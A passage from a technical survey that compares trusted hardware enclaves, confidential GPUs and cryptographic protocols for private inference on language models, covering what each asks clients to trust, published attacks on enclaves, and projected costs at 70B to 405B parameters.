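Breaking Slalom's enclave exposes the input directly. Otak's enclaves work only in the offline phase and hold seeds, masks and keys. A chip maker that could read these through a backdoor but could not see the servers' messages would learn nothing about any input.

If the same attacker also sees one server's messages, the protection fails. In the example, both servers see the masked value 7. An attacker who also knows the mask, 5, gets the hidden value, 2. In Otak's first version, where the enclaves also make the triples, the attacker can unmask the input and the weights in the same way.

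In the final version with one vendor, the attacker learns only the outputs of the linear layers, but these can be enough to recover the model's weights and another client's input. Applying ReLU to one layer's output gives the next layer's input, so with enough queries the attacker can solve for the next layer's weights. An attacker who can also submit queries knows the first layer's inputs for those queries, so it can find that layer's weights as well. If the first layer has enough outputs, the attacker can then work back to another client's input.

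A server's operator is best placed to extract the seed and unmask queries, because the enclave is in its own data centre and it already sees its server's messages. Both enclaves have the same seed, so the operator only has to break its own, even if the other cloud is honest. The seed also stays in use for a long time, so an operator that recorded its server's messages for a year and then extracted the seed could unmask the whole year's queries.

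With three vendors, the operator has to break two vendors' enclaves, because the three-party protocol protects against only one compromised party. In every version, two clouds that collude can combine their shares without attacking any hardware.

The dealer enclave could instead run at a third company. To compromise it, a server's operator would then need that company's help or a way to attack a chip on someone else's premises. But the dealer would again have to send the keys over the network, 17.1 GB for a single query to BERT-base.

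### Newer dealers in hardware

*TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves to speed up the comparisons in systems like Cheetah. Cheetah combines the results of its four-bit comparisons in pairs, which takes three rounds for eight blocks. In TAMI-MPC, SGX enclaves at the client and the server derive the necessary randomness from shared seeds, so the offline phase needs no messages.

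The enclaves also extend Beaver triples from products of two factors to products of many. They give the parties shares of the products of the masks in advance. The parties then reveal each block's result in masked form and can combine all eight results in one round. The number of mask products roughly doubles with each extra factor, so Li and colleagues reuse the ones that appear in several calculations.

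With TAMI-MPC, ResNet-50 took 108 seconds over a simulated mobile network on a client with an 800 MHz processor and 512 MB of memory, 4.86 times faster than with Cheetah. Li and colleagues tested BERT-base on a machine with a 64-core AMD processor. Over the same simulated network, it took 380 seconds with TAMI-MPC and 2,828 with BumbleBee. On a fast local network, it took 272 seconds with TAMI-MPC and 701 with BumbleBee. TAMI-MPC also used a custom accelerator chip, so the enclaves account for only part of the speedup.

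Li and colleagues claim that breaking an enclave during the online phase reveals nothing, because the enclave has already discarded the sensitive values, including masks that protect the weights. This holds only if the enclave also erases or replaces the seeds, since anyone with a seed can regenerate the discarded values.

A design called trusted DFA puts the dealer on the GPU chip. A small protected module next to the GPU's cache generates each function secret sharing key and uses it immediately, so the keys never cross the network. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the time for a BERT-base query on a local network from 18.8 seconds to 1.42, and for Llama-2-7B from 279 seconds to 18.0.

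Trusted DFA assumes that both hosts are semi-honest. Xue, Li and colleagues describe attacks a malicious host could make without breaking the module. The host could replay an old counter to make the module repeat a mask, which would reveal the difference between two private values. It could also add a small error to a hidden number just before a comparison and check whether the final answer changes. A change would show that the number was close to the threshold.

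The proposed VIGOR-DFA design attaches authentication tags to the shares, prevents randomness from being reused, and releases an answer only after the checks pass. Its estimated running times are 3.83 seconds for BERT-base and 63.1 seconds for Llama-2-7B, 2.7 and 3.5 times those of trusted DFA. These figures come from a performance model based on DFA, since nobody has built the chip.

The checks weaken the argument for combining the two approaches. The module has to see a masked value to verify it, and it also holds the mask, so it can recover the private value. Xue, Li and colleagues acknowledge that function secret sharing therefore adds no formal secrecy over having the module compute the function directly. They estimate that direct computation would also be slightly faster, at 3.82 seconds for BERT-base. The design still reduces how much hardware a client has to trust, because the module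 would take up 0.046% of the area of an NVIDIA A100 chip, and the rest of the GPU and its driver can be malicious.

### Running the parties inside enclaves

Hardware can also protect the cryptographic protocol instead of replacing part of it. Each computing party runs its usual protocol inside its own enclave, and the enclaves share no seed. *HOT Protocol* (2025), a system for managing private keys, runs its MPC nodes inside Intel TDX and AMD SEV virtual machines. It relies mainly on the cryptography and uses the hardware as extra protection. An attacker who breaks one node's enclave gets only that node's share of a key.

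*CryptDough* (2026), an MPC system for data analysis, does not rely on enclaves, but its security analysis explains why running MPC inside them is strong. Each party handles only random-looking shares, so information that leaks from one party through its power use or memory access reveals nothing about the data. The same would apply to two servers running a neural network. Even if their operators colluded, they would have to break both enclaves to combine the shares. Attestation would also give the client evidence that each server is running the agreed program, whereas semi-honest security otherwise depends on assuming this.

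This arrangement does not make inference faster, because the parties still exchange all the MPC traffic and the enclaves add overhead. It also offers little protection against a bug in software that both parties run. *CryptDough* counts its entire codebase as trusted, because a flaw in any part could undermine the guarantees.

### When an attacker must defeat both

An obvious objection to combining the approaches is that the client has to accept the assumptions of both. The reply is that an attacker then has to defeat both, but this is true of only some designs:

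| Design | What one enclave or module holds | What an attacker needs to read private data |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom | input and all intermediate values | one broken enclave |
| VIGOR-DFA | masks and masked values | one broken module, or two colluding hosts |
| TAMI-MPC | masks, during preparation | one broken enclave and one party's messages |
| Otak, one vendor | masks | one broken enclave and one server's messages, or two colluding clouds |
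| Otak, three vendors | part of each mask | enclaves from two vendors and one server's messages, or two colluding clouds |
| Each party in its own enclave | one party's shares | two broken enclaves |

The reply holds fully for the last design. For Otak with one vendor, it holds against an outsider who can reach the enclaves or the servers but not both. The objection is right about a server's operator, who already has the messages and so needs to break only one enclave to expose the data. Two-party cryptography without a dealer would still protect the data from that operator. Using three vendors means the operator must break two enclaves, but it does not protect against collusion between the clouds.

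The objection is weaker against systems that already need a dealer. SIGMA's client must trust an organisation to act as the dealer. If that organisation runs the dealer's program in an enclave, its staff would have to break the chip to read the masks. Moving the enclaves to the computing servers saves traffic and removes the client's dependence on a third organisation, but it gives each server's operator physical access to a chip that holds every mask. Das and colleagues warn that systems with the same reported speed can have different security guarantees if one uses a helper. The location of a dealer enclave also changes those guarantees.

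## What each approach asks you to trust

Every design for private inference protects against some adversaries but not others. Hardware-based designs mostly fail against people who can physically access the chip or sign attestations for it, while cryptographic designs mostly fail against parties that break the protocol's rules or collude. The table describes each design in its usual published form. Its rows show whether the adversary can read the client's input, except for the last, which concerns the model's weights.

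| Adversary | Slalom-style splitting | Confidential GPU | Two-party protocols (Delphi, Cheetah) | Three-party protocols (PUMA) | Non-interactive HE (NEXUS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host that only watches | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Host that changes its own software | safe unless the enclave has a flaw | safe unless the CPU or GPU protection has a flaw | exposed in Delphi, no guarantee in the others | no guarantee | safe |
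| Someone with physical access to a server | exposed on current server chips | exposed on current server chips | sees what the host sees | sees what one host sees | sees only ciphertext |
| Chip maker, or holder of a stolen attestation key | exposed | exposed | safe | safe | safe |
| Colluding servers | only one server | only one server | only one server, unless there is a dealer | exposed if any two collude | only one server |
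| Someone who records traffic and breaks it later | depends on the client's connection to the enclave | depends on the client's connection to the enclave | depends on the homomorphic encryption | one server's records are useless, two servers' are enough | depends on the homomorphic encryption |
| Malicious client, after the weights | sees only answers | sees only answers | can recover weights from semi-honest protocols | sees only answers | sees answers, plus noise that the server must hide |

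### Physical access to the server

Hardware vendors have never promised to stop someone who opens the server, but such attacks used to look expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research put the cost of equipment for spying on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, at around $170,000. Three attacks from autumn 2025 needed $1,000 or less.

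All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. They exploit the deterministic memory encryption of server chips, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", an attacker who has learned which ciphertext stands for which word can read every later value there without breaking the cipher.

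Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer costing less than 50 euros to access protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff in a data centre have, and leaves no trace. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted SGX attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign its reports. The WireTap researchers said that anyone with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code unprotected (The Hacker News, 2025). Both attacks applied to servers with the older DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

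TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment that Chuang and colleagues built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attacker must also control the operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but a host already does. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine whose security status was up to date, and could then sign reports for SGX or TDX enclaves that did not exist. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite an AMD feature that hides the encrypted memory from the host's software.

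A confidential GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, so Chuang and colleagues could bypass it without reading the GPU's memory. They forged the CPU's report, paired it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the workload with no protection. One of their targets was a language-model service built on software from Phala, the company whose account of the start-up procedure appeared earlier.

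NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs and release their session keys only after the attestation reports pass verification, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This does not help a client who accepted a forged CPU report at the start. Future GPUs are unlikely to encrypt their own memory, because they read the weights on every pass through the network and, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes, encryption would slow every read.

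An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign reports for any computer, so he needs physical access to only one chip, which may be one he bought himself. A cloud administrator could use such a key to pass off an ordinary virtual machine as an enclave without ever opening a server, and a client who checks only the signature would send it the prompt. Intel can revoke a key that it knows has leaked, but it may not find out about the theft.

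### How the vendors replied

Both processor makers said these attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It pointed to a 2021 publication that said Intel's server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against physical attackers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position for DDR5 machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

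The vendors do fix flaws that firmware updates can correct. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack that AMD considered out of scope but released fixes for anyway. Memory encryption, however, is built into the chip, and Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change it. They therefore expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer server processors, but only as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which make the processor use the wrong memory location. Intel doesn't claim that the mode stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in TEE.fail.

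The remaining defence is to know where the chip is. Chuang and colleagues suggest that clients accept only processors in locations known to be physically secure, and some blockchain services have started building such checks. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Both remedies require some trust in the operator, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

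How much physical attacks matter depends on the arrangement. In arrangement B, a client may reasonably believe that a large cloud provider guards its buildings well, even if one of its many administrators might misuse a password. Fitting an interposer to thousands of servers is also much harder than copying their memory with a software command. Physical attacks are a greater concern when a small provider hosts its own model in its own rack, because the person the client wants to keep out has physical access to the server. The same is true in arrangement C, where the adversary owns the machine.

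Slalom's original hardware is a partial exception, because Tramèr and Boneh used a desktop SGX chip with the stronger memory protection that server chips lack. Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop processors, so a Slalom system built today would probably run on a server chip.

### The maker of the chip

Even without a physical attack, a processor's manufacturer can forge an attestation report, because whoever holds its signing key can certify a fake chip. Designs for private inference openly assume that this won't happen. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) let several parties query a language model inside an enclave. The parties trust the manufacturer and anything signed with its attestation key, and Duddu and He leave side channels out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), published about three months after TEE.fail, attests properties of large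 models running on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It trusts the GPU hardware and excludes memory-bus attacks and physically swapped GPUs.

A confidential GPU usually needs two manufacturers to be honest, one for the CPU and one for the GPU. Each chip handles the prompt unencrypted, so either manufacturer alone could expose it, even though both signatures are required. Otak is safer in this respect because each of its three vendors has only part of a mask.

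Cryptographic protocols have no such key holder. The client must still trust its own computer and the program that encrypts its input, and in arrangement A the model owner may well have written that program. If the program secretly sent the decryption key along with the ciphertext, homomorphic encryption would not protect the input. With trusted hardware, the program could skip the attestation check, so this risk favours neither approach. The client can at least inspect the program, because it runs on the client's own machine.

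### Attacks that need only software

Vendors promise that trusted hardware will keep out a host that controls all the software on a machine, but researchers defeated this protection several times in 2026, at least on AMD processors.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), disclosed in April by researchers at ETH Zurich, shows that a malicious host can reroute traffic on the processor's internal interconnect while the machine starts up, which causes AMD's security co-processor to set up the protection incorrectly. The host can then read and write the memory of any protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack needs no physical access and succeeds every time. *BreakFAST* (2026) also misconfigures the interconnect, this time to make the co-processor write sensitive data on the attacker's behalf. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues,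 2026) instead exploits the part of the processor that keeps track of a program's working memory, and fully breaks the integrity of protected virtual machines.

AMD treated the routing flaw, unlike the bus attacks, as a vulnerability. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) credits the same three ETH Zurich researchers and lists firmware fixes for AMD's main server processors. The fixes are dated 26 November to 15 December 2025, four months before the public disclosure. It also gives the version number that a patched machine's attestation report should show, so that clients can refuse machines with older versions. AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and described a possible loss of integrity, while Schlüter and colleagues claim a loss of confidentiality too. A client with a secret in a protected machine has reason to rely on the researchers' account, since they built the attack.

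All three attacks concern SEV-SNP, one of the CPU technologies that can accompany a confidential GPU. They do not apply directly to Intel's TDX, which has a different design but may have flaws of its own. A vendor can often block a software attack with an update, so clients who insist on current firmware are exposed mainly between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. An update cannot protect prompts that an unpatched machine has already processed.

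### Masks from a fixed set

Split execution adds a risk because its security also depends on how the enclave makes its masks. Even assuming a perfect enclave, Saini and colleagues broke several split designs using only algebra.

Some designs save time by preparing K secret random vectors at start-up and mixing them with fresh random coefficients for every query. These masks have the same weakness as masks from a public table, because every one is a combination of the same K vectors. Suppose a layer takes three numbers modulo 31 and the enclave mixes two fixed vectors, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 1). There are 31³ = 29,791 possible masks, but the enclave can produce at most 31² = 961 of them. They all satisfy 2m₁ + 5m₂ − 4m₃ = 0, because both fixed vectors do. Computing the left-hand side for a masked input therefore cancels the mask and leaves the same combination of the original input's numbers.

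Slalom's proof requires every possible mask to be equally likely for every query, and masks from a small fixed set are far from meeting that requirement. A mask for one layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 numbers, and if K is 10, every mask satisfies the same 14,326 independent equations.

Saini and colleagues first attacked the protection of weights in TransLinkGuard, a system that runs a provider's model on a user's device and locks the weights by shuffling them. The enclave must shuffle the data to match, and a mask is supposed to hide the shuffle from the GPU. In the example, suppose the hidden data is a single 1 and two zeros. The GPU might see (11, 6, 14), which is (0, 0, 1) plus three times the first fixed vector and four times the second. Applying the equation gives 2 × 11 + 5 × 6 − 4 × 14 = −4. The factor −4 belongs to the third position, so the shuffle put the 1 there. By repeating this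 for every position, an attacker learns the whole shuffle and can unlock the weights.

On a single processor thread, the attack recovered one layer's shuffle in about 6 minutes for Llama-3-8B and 101 minutes for Llama-3.1-405B. It succeeded every time once the attacker had seen K independent masks. The attack time grew only in proportion to K, and mixing a random subset of the vectors required more observations but did not prevent the attack. The recovered copy of Llama-3-8B was as accurate as the original and generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

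The second attack targeted the hidden test inputs that SOTER and another split system, TSQP, use to check the GPU's work. The enclave makes each test by mixing a fixed set of inputs, ten in SOTER's case, so all of SOTER's tests lie in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who controls the GPU and has learned this space can recognise a test, answer it correctly and return wrong results for everything else.

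Saini and colleagues ran both attacks on simulations of the protocols, not on the original systems. For the integrity attack, they also drew the real data from a normal distribution. The algebra does not depend on these choices, but their claim that TransLinkGuard needs a fixed set of masks rests on an argument about speed. The first token took 187 seconds when the enclave made a fresh mask and computed its effect while the user waited, compared with 3.61 seconds when it used a fixed set.

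That comparison leaves out Slalom's own method, which is to prepare fresh masks before the query arrives and use each one once. The attacks do not work against this method, because the data the GPU receives in one query reveals nothing about the masks in the next. Saini and colleagues estimate that the masked layers of Llama-3-8B need more than 2 seconds of processor time per token, so preparing fresh masks for a 500-token answer would take the enclave more than 16 minutes of processor time. A designer who wants the security proof therefore has to accept a long offline phase, which is probably why some designers did not use fresh masks.

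Slalom's integrity check also reuses a secret, but unlike SOTER's tests, that secret never passes through the GPU.

### A server that breaks the protocol

The proofs behind cryptographic inference also rely on an assumption about how the parties behave. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems they audited assume semi-honest parties. Four systems defend against malicious parties, and the adversary model of the other three is unclear.

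Delphi is a semi-honest protocol, and a server that cheats in it can read the client's input as well as spoil the answer. The client runs the server's garbled circuits without being able to see what they compute. In the running example, an honest circuit gives the server only the masked result of the ReLU, (4, 11). A dishonest server could build a circuit that only adds the shares, and the client would return (9, −1). The server knows the weights, so it can solve 2a + 3b = 9 and a − 4b = −1 to get the client's input, a = 3 and b = 1. The client's final answer would be wrong, but the server would already have the input.

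Semi-honest security still protects against many realistic threats. A thief who copies the server's memory, an employee who reads the logs and a court that demands stored records all get nothing useful, because they see only data from an honest run. Semi-honest security does not protect against an intruder who can change the server's program, and in arrangement A the client cannot check which program the server runs. Confidential hardware is stronger here because changing the program changes the fingerprint in the attestation report.

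Non-interactive homomorphic encryption avoids the problem because the client sends one ciphertext and takes no further part in the computation. The server never gets a message that depends on the decrypted data, and whatever program it runs, it ends up with ciphertexts that it cannot read. But if the client visibly rejects a strange answer, for example by sending the same query again, the server learns something about what the ciphertext contained.

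Published code can also lack protections that a protocol's security proof relies on. Gazelle's code left out the step that hides the noise in returned ciphertexts, a protection called circuit privacy. Like the insecure offline phase in the Slalom prototype, this gap does not refute the design, because research code is usually written to measure speed. However, the measured speeds are then those of a system with less protection than the one in the paper.

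### Servers that collude

PUMA and other three-party protocols depend on the servers not sharing their pieces with each other. In the earlier example, where the client split x = 3 into 10, 20 and 4, server A lacks only the 4. If server C sends it to A, A can add the three pieces and get 34, which is 3 modulo 31. C would need to send one number for each secret value, and could do so at any time, outside the protocol, without the client or server B noticing.

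Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, six use several servers and another six use a helper such as a dealer. Designs with several servers run best over a fast local network, because the servers exchange messages at nearly every step. The client would prefer servers with different owners, in different buildings and preferably under different laws, but the protocol runs slowest on servers arranged that way. Three servers in one data centre have fast connections but share an administrator, who could read the data on all three.

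Whether non-collusion is a stronger or weaker assumption than an honest chip maker depends on who the parties are. Contracts, reputations and legal departments discourage two competing cloud providers from pooling customer data, but no technical measure stops them. Attacking an enclave, by contrast, requires at least a flaw or an interposer. An attacker who extracts a key from one chip can deceive clients everywhere until the manufacturer revokes it, while two colluding operators expose only their own customers.

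### Traffic that someone records now

An adversary who cannot read a message today may store it and wait for a better attack, such as a large quantum computer.

With Delphi, a recording of the traffic would contain the encrypted mask from the offline phase and the masked input, (27, 21), from the online phase. Someone who later broke the homomorphic encryption could recover the mask, (7, 11), and add it to the masked input modulo 31 to get the original input, (3, 1). With non-interactive homomorphic encryption, the ciphertext contains the input itself. Both approaches depend on the hardness of problems like learning with errors, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm.

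With an enclave, the recording would contain the client's encrypted connection. A large quantum computer would break the older methods that two computers use to agree on a key, but the newer standard relies on a relative of learning with errors. A client that connects to an enclave with the newer method therefore relies on much the same mathematical assumption as a client that uses homomorphic encryption. The enclave adds a further risk if it uses the same decryption key for many clients over a long period, because someone who extracts that key from the chip next year can read this year's recordings. An enclave can avoid this risk by creating a new key for every session and then erasing it.

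Of the three approaches, only three-party protocols ensure that no amount of computing power can extract the input from what one server holds, because that server's two pieces of the input are compatible with every possible input. But the operators must keep their promise not to collude for as long as the records exist. If one operator buys another ten years later and both have kept their logs, the new owner can add up the pieces to recover the input.

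### Whether the answer is correct

A client may also want to know that the provider ran the model it advertised. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that organisations sometimes claim to run one program when others suspect them of running another.

Trusted hardware has the advantage on integrity, through attestation and, in Slalom, Freivalds' check on the GPU's results, but both depend on the enclave. A client that accepts a forged attestation report loses integrity as well as privacy, because the forger can run any model. Maverick avoids this because its client does the check itself.

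Semi-honest protocols and homomorphic encryption give the client no evidence that the answer is correct. The client can occasionally test the server by sending an encrypted input whose answer it already knows. Unlike SOTER's tests, encrypted tests look the same to the server as any other query. A server that cheated on one query in ten would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests. The tests would miss a server that cheated only once, on the query that mattered. They also can't show that the server used the right model from the beginning unless the client got the known answers from another source.

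Protocols with malicious security prevent cheating instead of sampling for it. In one textbook defense against a dishonest circuit builder, the server makes 40 copies of every circuit, and the client tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether to open and inspect it or run it. The server gets away with a bad circuit only if it guesses all 40 tosses, a chance of about one in a trillion. But this multiplies the circuit traffic by 40, and circuits already make up nearly all of Delphi's online traffic.

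Newer protocols attach a tag to every shared value, equal to the value multiplied by a secret key that the parties hold only as shares. With a key of 6, the value 3 has the tag 18. A party that secretly changes the 3 to a 4 must also change the tag to 24, which it can do only by guessing the key. A guess succeeds once in 31 times in this toy example, and real systems use far larger numbers. Freivalds' check works for the same reason, since a cheating party must match a value that depends on a secret it cannot see. But Slalom's enclave can check a whole layer with a few thousand multiplications, while tags roughly double the data in each multiplication and require extra triples to keep them correct. Because of tags and related checks, VIGOR-DFA is, by its designers' estimate, roughly three times as slow as trusted DFA, even with a trusted module on the chip that does the checking.

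## Speed and cost at the scale of current models

Cryptography can protect an input even from someone who physically opens the server, but it takes far longer than trusted hardware. A language model runs almost as fast in an enclave or on a confidential GPU as it does unprotected. Cryptographic protocols take roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as an unprotected GPU, and most published tests use models much smaller than those behind current chatbots.

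### Language models inside CPU enclaves

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, entirely inside enclaves and compared it with the same software running unprotected. They used versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) on two servers, each with two recent Intel processors. They tested both SGX and TDX. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware.

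On one processor, SGX slowed inference by 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7%. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from virtualization, since an ordinary virtual machine was 1.8 to 5.4% slower than the bare machine. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters slowed by 3.1 to 13.1%. With protection, the delay between tokens stayed well below 200 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to read a word.

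Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to and from memory, so work that does more arithmetic per byte slows down less. Processing 64 queries together under TDX cut the slowdown from 7–10% to about 2%. Longer inputs also reduced it, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the stored keys and values from earlier tokens no longer fit in the processor's fast cache, and the slowdown grew again.

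The 70B model did not fit in the memory attached to one processor. With both processors, TDX slowed inference by 12 to 24%, and the 70B model took more than 200 milliseconds per token. SGX slowed inference by up to 230%. Encrypting all traffic between the processors takes time, but Chrapek and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to software. The TDX driver did not follow their instructions about which processor's memory to use, and SGX presented all the memory as a single block. Better drivers could fix both problems.

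### Confidential GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues also ran the 7B model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU rented from Azure, with and without its confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 7.5% for the smallest jobs and 4.4% for the largest. The GPU's memory is not encrypted, so the arithmetic runs at full speed. The extra time comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU and starting each program on the GPU. These steps take about as long for a large job as for a small one.

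The confidential GPU was much faster than the CPUs but more expensive to rent. It cost up to twice as much per token as rented CPUs with TDX for one query at a time, and the same at 128 simultaneous queries. With four simultaneous queries, the CPUs had an 86% cost advantage, which became a 10% disadvantage when the input length doubled. CPU enclaves therefore suit small models with few users.

These GPU results cover one small model on one chip. The rented H100 has room for a model of about 30B parameters, so a 70B model needs several. Because the direct links between H100s are unprotected, confidential H100s must send data to one another through the host's CPU. Joining several confidential virtual machines with one GPU each is also slow, because traffic between them reaches only about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs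 encrypt the direct links, so data no longer has to go through the CPU, but the 4 to 8% loss on one H100 doesn't show how much a 70B model would lose on several Blackwell chips.

### Why split execution needs both chips in one machine

Slow connections are even worse for split execution, because the enclave has to wait for the GPU each time it hands over an operation. SpliTEE hands over 169 operations in every pass through the 3B version of Llama. If the GPU were in another building, one exchange might take a millisecond, and an enclave that waited for each operation in turn would spend 169 milliseconds per token waiting. SpliTEE's total running time for Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size, was about 45 milliseconds per token.

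At 30 milliseconds per exchange across a country, each token would take over five seconds and a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes. The enclave could combine some operations, since the queries, keys and values in attention come from the same input. It would still need several exchanges per layer, because each step depends on the previous result.

Moving data between the enclave and the GPU adds to the delay, and Slalom moves 50 MB per VGG16 image. A client who wants to keep the enclave at home and use a GPU in a distant data centre can therefore benefit from split execution only if they can tolerate the delay.

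### How large a model cryptography has handled

Das and colleagues recorded the largest model that each of the 62 cryptographic systems in their collection had run. The record was 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 (Iron), 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (SIGMA). It was still 13 billion when they stopped adding systems in July 2026, although the largest public models had reached about a trillion parameters by 2025.

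Two systems ran larger models, but Das and colleagues leave them out of the record. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 2.8B parameters per token. FLUTE ran a 70B model but encrypted only part of the computation. The 13B record would be lower if every system had to meet the same conditions, because SIGMA's result covers only the online phase and relies on a dealer, while Iron's covers the whole computation with two parties.

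### One comparable pair in 1,891

The 62 systems form 1,891 pairs. Das and colleagues checked whether the two systems in each pair had published results under the same conditions. They compared the data protected, the adversary and number of parties, the type of model, how closely the protected model follows the original, which phases the timing covers, whether the timing is an average over many queries, and the network. They also checked whether both papers reported enough detail.

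Only 395 pairs ran the same type of workload. Requiring the same treatment of the model left 277, and also requiring the same adversary, protected data and timing left 58. Only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, passed all eight checks, because one reimplemented the other. Even these two papers differ on whether they count the client's preparation time in the total.

The checks are strict. BOLT and BumbleBee both run BERT-base between a client and a server and match on six checks, but the BOLT paper does not report whether its timing is an average over several queries, and the BumbleBee paper counts message rounds only for individual components. Das and colleagues therefore leave the pair unranked. If they had assumed that every missing detail matched, 93 pairs would have passed.

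Das and colleagues extracted the data by hand and had a language model read the papers again as a check. The two readings agreed on 70% of the facts. Most disagreements came from errors in converting the papers to text or from details that the language model did not infer, and the check led to corrections in 40 of 992 entries. A few more corrections could shift the exact counts a little but would not change the conclusion, because most pairs fail because of plain differences, such as a different number of parties. A claim that one cryptographic system is ten times as fast as another is rarely reliable unless someone has run both under the same conditions.

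### Projecting to 70 billion parameters

Since no conventional system has run a 70B model, Das and colleagues estimated how long such a run would take. They collected 256 measurements from 20 systems and extrapolated for each system only from its own data, so the conditions stayed fixed within each estimate.

For papers that covered several model sizes, cost was fitted to a curve proportional to P^β, where P is the number of parameters. For the keys that SIGMA's dealer prepares, β is 0.72. The keys for one pass through a 13B model take up 419 GB. A 70B model is 5.38 times as large, so its keys would take up about 5.38^0.72 ≈ 3.36 times as much space, or about 1.4 TB. The exponent is below 1 because the keys serve mainly the non-linear steps. Doubling a layer's width quadruples the number of entries in its weight matrices but only doubles the number of values that pass through the non-linear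 step.

When a paper reported only one measurement on a large model, Das and colleagues assumed that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. BumbleBee took 832 seconds per token on a 7B model, so their estimate for a 70B model is 8,320 seconds, or 2.3 hours, per token.

| System | Measured on 7B to 13B models | Projected, 70B | Projected, 405B | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s | online phase only, on GPUs |
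| PUMA | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h | fast local network, prompt processing not counted |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h | whole computation, on CPUs |
| NEXUS, 32 queries together | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min | four A100 GPUs, time divided by 32 |
| NEXUS, one query | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h | calculated from the row above |

All times are for one generated token. On one unprotected GPU server, a 70B model takes tens of milliseconds per token.

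### A 500-token answer

At 30 milliseconds per token, an unprotected 70B model writes a 500-token answer, a few paragraphs, in 15 seconds. A confidential GPU system would take about 16 seconds if it lost 8% of its speed, the most that one H100 lost.

At SIGMA's 115 seconds per token, the same 500-token answer would take about 16 hours. PUMA would need more than nine days and BumbleBee about 48 days. The SIGMA estimate may be too high for the online phase, because 115 seconds is the time for a complete pass through the model, and a key-value cache would save work on later tokens. The larger problem is that the estimate leaves out the dealer's work.

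### Keys, bandwidth and batches

Sending SIGMA's 1.4 TB of single-use keys for one pass through a 70B model takes about 20 minutes over a local network at 9.4 gigabits per second, ten times as long as the online phase. The 500-token answer would use about 700 TB of keys, which would take almost a week to send. Trusted DFA avoids the transfer, but the client has to trust a chip again.

Network traffic also limits speed. For a 70B model, Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 GB of traffic per token for SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token. This limit is most severe for BumbleBee, because the client is one of the two computing parties and may have an ordinary office or home connection. PUMA's traffic runs between its three servers. Over the 20-gigabit network used in its tests, its 21 GB per token would take about eight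 seconds to transfer, a small part of the projected 27 minutes.

NEXUS needs little network traffic, but its best time per query is the time for a batch of 32 queries divided by 32. Batching reduces the server time per query without shortening each client's wait. With a 70B model, a client would still wait about four hours for one token and 83 days for 500 tokens. A provider also needs enough simultaneous queries to fill a batch.

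### How the projections could fail

Das and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to SIGMA's three smaller models, up to 7B, and predicting the results for 13B. The predictions were within 7.7% for time, 2.5% for traffic and 5.3% for key size. But 13B is less than twice the size of the largest model in that fit, while 70B and 405B are five and 31 times the size of the largest model anyone had measured.

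For systems with only one large measurement, the rate at which running time grows with model size has to be assumed. Das and colleagues varied this rate, β, from 0.8 to 1.2 and estimated that a 70B model would take tens of minutes with PUMA and a few hours with BumbleBee. The exact times are uncertain, but both systems remain three to five orders of magnitude slower than unprotected inference.

Larger models might also cross a threshold that a smooth curve can't predict, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the data may no longer fit in GPU memory, or homomorphic encryption may need larger parameters. Either change would make the projections too optimistic, while better software would make them too pessimistic, as has already happened for homomorphic encryption.

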